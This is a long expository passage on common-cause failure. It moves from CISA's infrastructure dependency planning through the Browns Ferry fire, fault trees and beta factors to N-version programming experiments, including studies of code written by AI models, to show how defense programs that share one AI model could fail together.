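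An all-hazards view is also useful because a shared service can fail without an attack. After the outages of November 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that no cyberattack was tied to the Federal Aviation Administration's ground stop. Starks (2026), in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*, reports Andersen's concern that a surge of AI-discovered software flaws may have drawn attention away from withstanding technical trouble of every kind. His concern comes close to an argument for all-hazards planning, although CISA is supposed to be moving away from that approach.

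### A register in place of a map

The administration plans to set priorities mainly through a National Risk Register. The order requires the register to identify and quantify natural and malicious risks to infrastructure, for use in federal budgets, intelligence work and investment by states and companies. It was due within 240 days, by mid-November 2025. The Congressional Research Service could find no public copy in February 2026, and the June strategy treats the register as still to be implemented. No version appears to have been published by early December 2026.

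The strategy doesn't mention the NCFs, though it is too short and general for the omission to prove that CISA has abandoned them. A register could supply the probabilities that the function map lacks. But a register with separate rows for cyberattacks, epidemics and power failures could have a good estimate for each and still miss a cloud service that the defenses against all three shared. Whoever compiles the register would need dependency data to avoid this, and might also have to include joint failures that look speculative until somebody finds the link.

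### Fewer analysts and fewer private conversations

Filling in a dependency map requires companies to disclose information they would rather keep private. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let companies and officials legally talk in confidence, because their meetings were exempt from open-meeting rules. DHS ended the council in March 2025. The department also closed several advisory bodies, including the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board.

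Companies can still give DHS confidential information about their vulnerabilities under a 2002 law, so an analyst could in principle collect supplier lists one at a time and compare them. But companies have lost a protected setting for group discussion, where two of them might have discovered that they relied on the same supplier. In early 2026, DHS was reportedly finishing plans for a replacement for the old council, called ANCHOR, with somewhat more freedom to hold open meetings. Some observers hoped it would work better.

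The administration also wanted to shrink the National Risk Management Center, the part of CISA responsible for the function map. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut the budget line that supports the center from $133.9 million to $36.4 million. It would also have cut CISA's full-time employees from 3,294 to 2,324.

In November 2025 Congress enacted a stopgap that kept CISA at the previous year's funding level until January 30, 2026, when DHS's appropriations lapsed. In March the House passed a bill with $2.6 billion for CISA, between the $2.38 billion the administration had requested and the $2.87 billion of the year before. The Senate had not acted on it by March 10. Even if CISA's total is generous, the center might get little of it, since the money could go to other parts of the agency.

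It is unclear whether anyone is still updating the NCF data. In 2025 DHS shut down HIFLD Open, a public service that gave communities and researchers infrastructure data they could have used to build a substitute. Eligible government agencies kept access to the underlying collection.

### What CISA plans next

CISA remains interested in dependencies. On October 26, 2026, it released a ten-page strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*. The strategy promises guidance and best practices on third-party dependencies but mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). CISA also plans to analyze infrastructure data to decide where its resources would do the most good, according to *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

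A week later, Andersen sent CISA's leaders a memo on the agency's goals for fiscal year 2027. Geller (2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*) reports that one goal is to understand risky interdependencies between critical infrastructure systems. That is very close to the function map's purpose, whether or not CISA keeps using the map for it.

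The plans are still general. CISA promised to explain within 180 days, by late April 2027, how it would carry out the strategy and measure the results, and to report on progress after a year (Coker, 2026, *CISA 2030 Sets Out 'Aggressive, Anticipatory' Cyber Defense Strategy*). Critics doubt that CISA has the staff to carry out the strategy. They say budget cuts have badly weakened the agency, including in areas that the strategy emphasizes (Starks, 2026, *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*).

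Guidance would help each company examine its own suppliers, but somebody would still have to combine the results. Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency, might make this easier. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a report that recommends this to protect models and data centers from cascading cyberthreats. The designation would give CISA a formal relationship with model developers, though many of the developers' customers reach the models through contractors.

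CISA could start sooner with a smaller group. It has picked about 100 vital companies for talks on strengthening their security, according to *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026). If it asked all of them which cloud regions and AI models they relied on, it could compare the answers, much as European regulators compare the supplier registers that financial firms must keep.

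## Fault trees and common-cause screening after the Browns Ferry fire

If CISA asked 100 companies which AI models they relied on, the answers would show which models the companies shared, but not what would happen if one of those models failed, because some companies might have a working substitute and others might not. Nuclear engineers have methods for telling these cases apart. A fault tree shows which combinations of failures are enough to cause an accident, and common-cause screening looks for reasons several of those failures might happen together. The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shows why engineers need both.

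### The fire at Browns Ferry

The Browns Ferry plant near Decatur belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. On March 22, 1975, Units 1 and 2 were running at full power and a third reactor was under construction. The two running units shared a control room and a cable spreading room, where the control room's cables fan out toward the rest of the plant.

Some of the cables passed through an opening in the wall to the Unit 1 reactor building. Workers had broken the opening's seal to add more cables and were resealing it. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), they were using a candle flame to check a temporary seal for air leaks when the seal caught fire. The pressure was slightly lower in the reactor building, so the draft drew the fire through the wall. The workers fought the part they could see and apparently didn't realize the fire was spreading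 on the other side.

One of the workers beat the flames with a flashlight and then rags, according to the timeline in the NRC's *Risk Methods Insights Gained From Fire Incidents* (2001). Portable extinguishers failed too, and 15 minutes passed before the control room heard about the fire. The fire brigade was reluctant to spray water on live electrical equipment. The cables burned for about seven and a half hours, until firefighters put them out with water hoses, according to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013).

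Most of the fire damage was in an area of about 40 by 20 feet, but many cables ran through it. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976) puts the number of damaged cables at 1,611, including some that investigators assumed were damaged. Of these, 628 were safety-related, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the nuclear reaction stops, so Unit 1 had several emergency systems for cooling it. The fire disabled all of them, along with many of Unit 2's. The NRC traced much of the damage in Unit 1 to a few power sources:

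| Power lost | What stopped working |
|---|---|
| A 120-volt source | All the instruments that monitored neutrons, and so the reactor's power |
| Two 250-volt boards | High Pressure Coolant Injection, Reactor Core Isolation Cooling, and 7 of the 11 relief valves that lower the reactor's pressure |
| Several 480-volt boards | Core Spray, Residual Heat Removal, and Standby Liquid Control, a backup way to stop the nuclear reaction |

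The plant's diverse pumps shared a dependency on electricity. The pumps for High Pressure Coolant Injection and Reactor Core Isolation Cooling ran on steam from the reactor instead of electric motors, which should have made them hard to disable by cutting the power, but the steam had to pass through valves that needed electricity.

The operators kept the fuel under water by using equipment that nobody had counted on for emergencies. They increased the flow from a small pump that normally served the control rods, although the plant's procedures did not include this use of the pump. This gave them time to bring in a larger pump from the ordinary water system. An audit of the emergency systems alone would have missed these substitutes and could also have missed the dependencies.

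### Why the backups failed together

Reactor designers install safety equipment in redundant sets called trains. At Browns Ferry, builders had mistakenly put power cables from opposite trains in the same tray, although NRC guidance already prohibited this. A fire in that tray could cut power to both trains.

The indicator lights in the control room created a less obvious link. They only showed operators the state of the power system, so designers had not treated their wiring as safety equipment or kept it apart from other cables. The designers thought resistors would isolate the lights from the safety circuits. But when the insulation burned away, short circuits fed power backward through the light circuits and held circuit breakers open, which cut off the safety equipment. Staff restored some of this equipment during the fire by disconnecting the lights.

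An organization chart or a list of safety systems would never reveal this kind of dependency. The safety equipment could work without the lights, but the lights mattered because of how they were wired.

At a hearing that September, Senator Joseph Montoya asked why 209 earlier inspections of the plant had missed the problems behind the fire. The NRC explained that its inspectors checked representative samples and applied the results to the whole plant. Sampling is a sensible way to estimate how many cables are in poor condition, but it can miss a tray that holds cables for both trains if that tray isn't in the sample. This problem can exist even when every cable in the tray is in perfect condition.

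Reactors in other countries had similar fires. Of the 25 fires that the NRC studied in 2001, six badly weakened the plant's ability to cool its core. At Narora in India in 1993, a turbine fire blacked out the plant because the cables for its two power trains ran close together.

### Drawing a fault tree

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) documented a method that the NRC had been teaching its staff since 1975. It became the leading technical source on the subject, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002).

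An analyst starts with the top event, which is the failure being analyzed, and asks what could directly cause it. The analyst then asks the same question about each cause, continuing down to basic events, which are failures that need no further explanation for the analysis, such as a motor burning out. The analyst has to judge where to stop. One might stop at "the AI service is down", while another might continue to the cloud region and the data center's power.

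Gates connect causes to effects. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough to produce the effect, while an AND gate requires all of them. Gates can therefore record alternatives, which plain arrows on a dependency map leave out.

Suppose a building has two pumps, A and B, and either can keep the basement dry. Both take their electricity from one supply, S. The top event is that neither pump works:

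```
Neither pump works (AND)
├── Pump A doesn't run (OR)
│   ├── A breaks down
│   └── S fails
└── Pump B doesn't run (OR)
    ├── B breaks down
    └── S fails
```

In symbols, the top event is:

(A or S) and (B or S)

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: A and B, A and S, S and B, and S and S. The last is simply S. Since S is enough on its own, the combinations "A and S" and "S and B" add nothing, and the expression reduces to:

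S or (A and B)

Each remaining combination is a minimal cut set, a set of failures just sufficient to produce the top event. Its order is the number of failures in it, so S is a cut set of order one, and A and B together form one of order two. In a tree with thousands of events, a computer does the same algebra.

Finding minimal cut sets requires no failure rates, so *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* classes them as a qualitative result. The cut sets of order one are the most urgent when checking whether defenses are independent. If S were an AI model and A and B were the separate faults of two programs, the tree would show that losing the model alone could stop both programs.

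But the tree gives this answer only if S has the same name in both branches. If the analyst writes "A's power" in one and "B's power" in the other, without noticing that they are the same supply, every cut set contains two failures and the building appears to have no single weak point. If each pump breaks down with a probability of 0.01 and the supply fails with a probability of 0.001, the true probability of losing both pumps is about 0.0011. The mislabeled tree gives about 0.00012, roughly a ninth of the true value. An analyst could easily make the same mistake with two products that run on the same AI model under different brand names.

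### What a tree leaves out

A fault tree shows only the dependencies that the analyst drew. The Browns Ferry fire was a cut set of order one for the top event "Unit 1 loses all emergency core cooling", but a tree would have included it only if the analyst had traced the cables.

Analysts often have a good reason to leave a component off a fault tree. The NRC found that models of ordinary equipment failures usually omit cables, because cables rarely fail on their own. The omission becomes a problem when a fire destroys hundreds of them at once. The same reliability that leads analysts to omit a component can also lead everyone to rely on it. Analysts might leave cloud identity services and widely used AI models off a defense program's fault tree for similar reasons.

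Fire models do include cables, but they assume that builders put each cable where it belonged. The NRC considered this acceptable in 2001 because people rarely discover routing errors like the one at Browns Ferry. Such errors may be rare, or few people may have looked for them.

Staff can also create a dependency during an emergency. At the Oconee plant in South Carolina in 1989 and at Chernobyl in 1991, staff cut power to undamaged equipment so that firefighters could work safely. The experts who reviewed these fires for the NRC knew of no analysis that had accounted for such shutdowns. Defense programs could fail together in the same way if security officials suspected an attack on a shared AI service and disconnected every agency that used it.

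Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) acknowledged in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* that many things seemed evident only after the fire.

### Allowing for the rest with a beta factor

The beta-factor model lets engineers account for common causes of failure they may have missed. It adds a basic event to the fault tree for an unspecified common cause that disables every component in a group. Beta (β) is the fraction of each component's failures that come from such causes.

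Return to pumps A and B, but ignore the supply. Let each pump fail with a probability *p* of 0.01, and let β be 0.1. The common cause then has a probability of β*p*, or 0.001. That leaves each pump with a probability of (1 − β)*p*, or 0.009, of failing by itself. Adding the two ways of losing both pumps gives:

joint failure ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.00108

If the pumps were independent, the probability of both failing would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the common cause makes joint failure nearly 11 times as likely.

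Buying more pumps of the same kind hardly helps:

| Identical pumps | Probability that all fail if independent | Probability that all fail with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

β is also roughly the probability that the second pump has failed if the first one has. Here that probability is about 11%, compared with 1% if the pumps were independent. The NRC uses similar reasoning when it judges how serious a plant's mistake was. If poor maintenance disabled one pump, it may have weakened the others too, so the agency's analysts adjust the probability of a common-cause failure.

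Analysts estimate β mostly by counting past failures. If 200 pumps failed and 20 of those failures belonged to common-cause events, β would be about 0.1. The NRC drew its estimates from the event reports that plant operators file and from a database of equipment failures. Because plants differ, analysts also have to judge whether an event at one plant could have happened at another.

The resulting numbers are less reliable than they look. Common-cause failures are rare, so the estimates rely on few events. Analysts may have to assign a single cause to an event that had several, or apply data from a pair of pumps to a group of four. A β based on many plants is also a long-run average, so it doesn't reflect whether a particular plant has just put both trains' cables in the same tray.

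The model is also crude because it assumes that a common cause disables the whole group. A bad batch of bearings might ruin only two pumps out of four. More detailed versions, such as the alpha-factor model, assign separate probabilities to losing two components, three components and so on, but they need more data.

Defense programs have no comparable record of joint failures, so any β for them would be a guess, but trying several values could still be useful. If two programs each fail with a probability of 0.01, even a β of 0.01 roughly doubles the probability that both fail. An agency that claims its program is independent of another is therefore claiming that β is very close to zero, and it should be able to explain why.

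Analysts also have to avoid counting the same cause twice. Once they find a shared supply and draw it in the tree, β should cover only the causes that remain unknown, so ideally it shrinks as the map improves. Engineers can use a cut set to identify which cable to move, but they can't use β for this.

### Screening for common causes

Finding the cable takes a different kind of work. The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988), which the agency produced with the power industry's research institute, became a basis for later practice. The NRC followed it with a set of guidelines, NUREG/CR-5485, and the IAEA published procedures of its own in 1992. Before estimating any probabilities, analysts carry out a qualitative screening to decide which groups of components could plausibly fail together. For the two pumps in the basement, it might go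 like this:

1. **Group similar components.** The pumps are the same model and do the same job, so they form a group.
2. **List root causes.** A pump might fail because a bearing wears out, a mechanic uses the wrong oil, or water covers the motor.
3. **List coupling factors.** The same mechanic services both pumps on the same day, and both motors sit at the same height above the floor. There is no obvious reason for both bearings to wear out at once.
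4. **Check existing protections.** The mechanic runs the first pump for a week before servicing the second, which would probably reveal the wrong oil in time. Nothing protects the motors from a flood.
5. **Keep or drop the group.** Because of the flood, the analyst keeps the pumps for further study and writes down why the oil and the bearings matter less.

A root cause is the reason one component fails, and a coupling factor is the reason others fail with it. At Browns Ferry, the candle was a root cause and the shared cable tray was a coupling factor. Banning candles would have prevented that fire, but separating the cables would also have protected the plant against fires with other causes.

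Coupling factors fall into a few broad kinds:

| Coupling factor | What the components share | Example from Browns Ferry | Possible example among defense programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Parts, materials or a manufacturer | Cable insulation that burned easily | The same type of AI chip |
| Design | A layout, working principle or mistaken assumption | Light circuits whose resistors could not isolate them | The same base model behind several products |
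| Operation | Staff, procedures or a maintenance schedule | Candle tests at one cable opening after another | One contractor that updates every program on the same night |
| Environment | A location or surrounding conditions | Cables from opposite trains in one tray | The same cloud region |

A shared AI model could fit more than one row. Its weights belong under design, but the company that hosts it may also update it for everyone at once, which belongs under operation. An analyst who checked only for shared buildings would miss both dependencies.

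Checking the protections means finding out whether they work. The cable spreading room at Browns Ferry had a carbon dioxide system for putting out fires. But during construction someone had put metal plates behind the glass that workers were supposed to break to set it off by hand, and TVA had missed the plates in its own inspections.

Fire-retardant coatings are a more debatable case. Many plants coated their cables after the fire. The NRC's 1980 rules allowed plants to separate redundant trains by at least 20 feet with nothing combustible in between, as long as they also had fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or a similar system. Plants could instead enclose one train in a fire barrier. The NRC then decided that coated cables counted as combustible, because a coating slows a fire but doesn't prevent the insulation from burning. Utilities that had spent heavily on coatings had to make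 further changes. One of them sued on the industry's behalf and lost.

The utilities reasonably complained about the cost and the sudden change, but for a screening, the NRC was right to ask whether the trains were still linked. A coating made each cable safer without necessarily breaking that link. Similarly, better testing of a shared AI model might make it fail less often, but all its users would still depend on it.

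### How screening goes wrong

Screening can find a shared cable tray or maintenance crew before anything has failed, and it shows engineers what to change. It is therefore especially useful for defense programs that have used AI for only a year or two, though its results depend heavily on who does the screening.

Two analysts can agree on all the facts of an event and still classify it differently. They could attribute the Browns Ferry fire to human error, a flammable seal, a construction mistake or a flawed circuit design. An analyst who blamed the candle would search other plants for careless work practices, while one who blamed the lights would search for wiring not classified as safety equipment. Experts also disagreed about the remedies. An insurers' association made 35 to 40 recommendations after the fire, and the NRC's chairman, William Anders, told Congress that 20 or more clearly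 deserved adoption.

Drawing the groups too narrowly is a bigger danger for anyone comparing defenses, because the calculation normally treats components in different groups as independent. According to the NRC, a group usually consists of components with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. At Browns Ferry, these criteria could have put the electric pumps and the steam-driven pumps in separate groups, and nobody would have grouped a pump with an indicator light.

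Programs that defend against cyberattacks, outbreaks and disinformation look even less alike than pumps and lights, so grouping by overall similarity would separate them at the first step. An auditor should instead group programs by what they use, starting with one group for every program that calls an outside AI model, whatever its purpose. The auditor could do the same for cloud hosting and identity checks.

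Groups can also be too broad. Putting every program that uses the internet in a single group, for example, would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix. The NRC has been revising its guidance on how to define groups and how to treat failures that affect several reactors at one site, partly because uncertainty about both can lead analysts to overestimate the risk.

Screening results also go out of date. The wall opening at Browns Ferry was sealed until workers broke the seal to install more cables, so a review a month earlier might have found nothing wrong there. For this reason, the NRC told plants after the fire to review how they controlled construction and maintenance on running reactors. A defense program would similarly need a new screening whenever a contractor changed its model or cloud provider.

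### Learning from other countries' failures

Common-cause failures are so rare that most countries don't experience enough of them for a meaningful analysis, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Project Report*. The agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, runs the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), in which countries pool their records. Several countries started the project in 1994, and the NEA approved it in 1997. Its ninth phase ends in December 2026.

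By January 2014, the exchange had analyzed and publicly reported 1,346 events. It helps analysts estimate probabilities and also looks for ways to prevent such failures and for warning signs that inspectors could use. Some of its studies cover one kind of equipment, such as heat exchangers or the machinery that moves control rods. Others compare different kinds of equipment that failed because of aging or external conditions, and recent work also covers weaknesses in safety culture. The comparisons across equipment types are the closest model for an audit of defenses, because in them analysts look for the same cause in equipment that has little else in common.

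The exchange's records are mostly about physical equipment. Software raises the separate problem of whether code written by different teams will produce the same errors. Governments could still copy the basic arrangement by having agencies pool reports of AI and cloud failures, including brief or partial ones. The agencies might then notice that a health program and an election program had gone wrong on the same afternoon.

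Such a system would depend on people reporting small failures. About two days before the Browns Ferry fire, candles started two other fires in the same cable spreading room. Staff put one out with an extinguisher and discussed one at an operators' meeting, but nobody reported either to the NRC. An agency whose AI model misreads a few documents for an hour might have even less reason to tell anyone, especially if it believes no other agency uses the model.

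## Reactor software and the test of whether separately written programs fail together

A shared AI model is software, so failure records for pumps and valves are only a partial guide to how it might fail. The closest engineering precedent is the software in a reactor's protection system, the equipment that detects dangerous conditions and shuts the reactor down. A plant may have four redundant sets of this equipment, called divisions, but if all four run the same program, they share every mistake in it.

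### Why copies of a program fail together

Four identical pumps give some protection because they wear out at different times. Wyman and Johnson point out in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that even when hardware has a common weakness, the failures are often spread out over time. An inspector who finds corrosion in one pump may be able to keep the other three from failing.

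Software doesn't wear out. Its errors are written into it and stay hidden until an input triggers them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that a program that fails on a particular input will keep failing on it until someone fixes the fault.

Suppose a program gives the wrong answer in one emergency out of 10,000. If four copies receive the same readings, they all give the wrong answer in that emergency, so the chance that all four fail is still one in 10,000. Taking a vote among them would not catch the error, because they would all agree. The extra copies help if a computer breaks, but they add no protection against an error in the program.

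Three agencies that use one AI model are in a similar position. Their failures would overlap less, though, because the agencies send the model different text and its answers can vary from one run to the next.

### Assuming that similar parts fail together

In 1979 the NRC published a way to analyze this problem in a Westinghouse design. In 1994 it issued a general version, which Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* sets out step by step.

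The analyst first divides the system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures, including software errors, are unlikely to spread to anything else. It is usually a whole computer or network. Two programs on one computer normally belong to the same block, because the operating system that is supposed to keep them apart could fail. By the same reasoning, two agencies' accounts on one hosted AI service would probably belong to the same block.

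The analyst then decides which blocks are identical. Two blocks count as identical unless the chance that one cause disables both is acceptably low, so two computers of different makes might still count as identical. Anyone who claims that two blocks are diverse has to document the reasons.

Next, the analyst assumes that all the blocks in an identical set fail at once, in every division, and produce the most harmful credible output. The analyst doesn't need to work out which error would cause this. Preckshot considers it impossible to list every software error and leaves deciding whether to fix a weakness until after the analysis.

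For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, the analyst checks whether the ordinary control system, separate emergency equipment, or operators with enough time and information to act would still handle it. In a serious accident, for example, the surviving equipment must keep radiation doses within legal limits and the containment intact. The analyst repeats this check for every set of identical blocks.

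An auditor of the three agencies would assume that the shared model makes the most damaging mistakes it could. A doctor who phones the health agency about several strange cases would count as another way of catching an outbreak the model missed. A staff member who sees only the reports the model flags would not count, because that person would never see the reports it failed to flag.

### Six kinds of diversity

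Preckshot divides diversity into six kinds. The reactor examples below come from the method, and the last column suggests parallels.

| Kind | Example in a reactor | Possible example among defense programs |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An analog circuit and a digital one | An AI classifier and a fixed list of rules |
| Equipment | Computers with different processor architectures | Different types of AI chip |
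| Functional | Inserting control rods and adding boron, which both slow the nuclear reaction | Removing fake accounts and publishing accurate voting information |
| Human | Different staff calibrating each division | Different contractors maintaining each program |
| Signal | Neutron levels and reactor pressure | Hospital reports and wastewater samples |
| Software | Two separately designed programs that decide when to shut down | Two models with no common base model |

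Two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer count as more diverse than the same design from two manufacturers. Preckshot warns that many computers contain the same chips, and that two suppliers may even buy identical circuit boards from a third company and relabel them.

Programming language ranks last among the software differences because modern languages have much in common. Using a different company ranks first among the human differences, but a company with little reactor experience may make basic errors.

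The method leaves engineers to judge how much diversity is enough. Wood, Belles and colleagues (2010) tried to make that judgment more systematic in *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* by studying the combinations of diversity that nuclear plants and other industries had used. Their scoring method adds up weighted points for the differences between two systems, so engineers can compare a proposal with reference strategies. But two systems could score well and still share a component whose failure would disable both.

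NRC policy has become more flexible. In 1993 the agency's commissioners required a diverse backup wherever a common failure could disable a safety function. Staff proposed in 2022 to allow risk-informed arguments as well, and the commissioners agreed in 2023, so an applicant can now argue that a common failure would add too little risk to justify the usual backup. The 2024 revision of *Branch Technical Position 7-19*, an NRC guide for reviewers, added risk assessment specialists to those who examine such cases.

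This can save money where a backup would achieve little, but the argument requires an estimate of how often the software would fail in every division. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the very low failure rates such software requires, experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently. Any estimate that assumes independence would therefore rest on judgment.

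### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, several mediocre programs can make a very reliable system. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs were controlling wing flaps on the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden.

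In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and they published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote another 18.

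The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The tests were different for each program so that they wouldn't filter out mistakes that several students had made. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million inputs.

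The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some overlap would happen by chance. If the programs fail independently and *pᵢ* is the failure rate of program *i*, the probability that none fails on a given input is:

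*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇)

If *P*₀ is the probability that no program fails on an input and *P*₁ is the probability that exactly one does, the probability that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. If the programs failed independently, their measured failure rates would produce about 126 coincident failures in a million inputs. The actual number was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

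Programs by students who had taken different classes also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all 323. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one input.

Some of the mistakes were easy for anyone to make. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. This mistake caused one program to fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed whenever the second did. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

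### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own work before the 200 acceptance tests. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although the UCLA experiment may have used harder test cases.

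Avizienis also considered the task too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, while one in a later UCLA study was 64. But much of the longer specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left programmers less room to differ.

The UCLA researchers believed their results contradicted the experiment, because they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting their programs. But different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the published UCLA papers contained no statistical test of independence.

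Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most of its versions make the same error. Knight and Leveson answered that a system also fails if it can't give an answer when one is needed. The objection matters even less for defense programs that don't vote, because if a phishing email gets through and an outbreak goes unnoticed, it makes no difference whether the two errors were alike.

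The strongest evidence against the critics came from a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also found that the programs did not fail independently. The experiment used a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the group that analyzed the results. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults in the original 27 programs and concluded that minor changes in how the students worked would not have prevented many of the shared failures.

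None of these experiments used large programs written by professional teams, so the amount of overlap could be different in practice. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had tested. They claimed that the benefit of separate versions may be smaller than a calculation based on independence would predict, but did not claim that separate versions are useless.

### Why some inputs defeat everyone

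*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows that programs written by people who never communicate can still fail together, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the fraction of all programmers whose programs would get it wrong. If two programmers are chosen at random, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs (written *E*) gives:

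joint failure rate = *E*[*θ*²] = (*E*[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The term (*E*[*θ*])² is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance, Var(*θ*), measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. It is zero if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the programs fail together more often than independent ones would.

Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard, that 10% of separately written programs fail on each hard input, and that none fail on the rest. An average program then fails on 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of inputs, but here they both fail on 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). When one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

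Adding versions can even make the system less reliable, because a larger vote is more likely to produce a wrong majority on inputs that most programmers get wrong.

This model assumes that the programmers all come from one pool and have a free hand. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that deliberately use different methods. If methods A and B have their own difficulty functions, the joint failure rate becomes:

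*E*[*θ*ᴀ*θ*ʙ] = *E*[*θ*ᴀ]*E*[*θ*ʙ] + Cov(*θ*ᴀ, *θ*ʙ)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to struggle with the same inputs and negative if they tend to struggle with different ones. In the earlier example, each method might still find 10% of inputs hard, but not necessarily the same 10%:

| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.01%, the same as under independence |
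| None | 0 |

In theory, two programs written by different methods can fail together less often than independent programs would, if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. In practice, it is difficult to predict which inputs will be hard for each method. Littlewood and colleagues report clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single version, but no agreement on how much more.

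Using different kinds of signals may be a good way to keep defenses from failing on the same inputs. An AI model might miss an outbreak because doctors describe the symptoms in unusual words, and a second model reading the same reports might well miss it for the same reason. A laboratory test of wastewater would not be affected by the wording, though it would have weaknesses of its own.

### Versions written by AI

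AI has made separate versions much cheaper to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with 23 AI models in place of the students. The models used five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they attempted, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

More than half of the 48 programs never failed on any of the million inputs. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometry mistake: they used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes different. Changing the programming language or the coding tool did not eliminate such shared failures.

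Majority voting still reduced the average number of inputs that caused a failure, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the technique is useful. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Most of the improvement seems to come from outvoting that program. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't correct a mistake that at least two of the three programs make.

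Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit from voting across 224 programming problems and 12 models. After they discarded programs that failed basic tests, individual programs solved a problem completely 88% of the time, and groups of five that voted did so 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%, and varying the instructions to the models made little difference.

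The best pair of models solved 97% of problems, less than the 98% the stronger model solved alone. An agency that adds a weaker model for diversity could therefore end up with a less reliable program.

Failures could also look more diverse than they were. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but Nogueira and colleagues traced most of them to the same flawed approach.

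Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models' failures may overlap less, since Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their sample failed in more distinctive ways. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

### How much a different supplier counts

In an audit of defense programs, different suppliers are evidence of diversity but not proof of it. Separate companies are more likely to have different staff, designs and software, but they may resell the same model, or their software may make the same mistakes on hard inputs.

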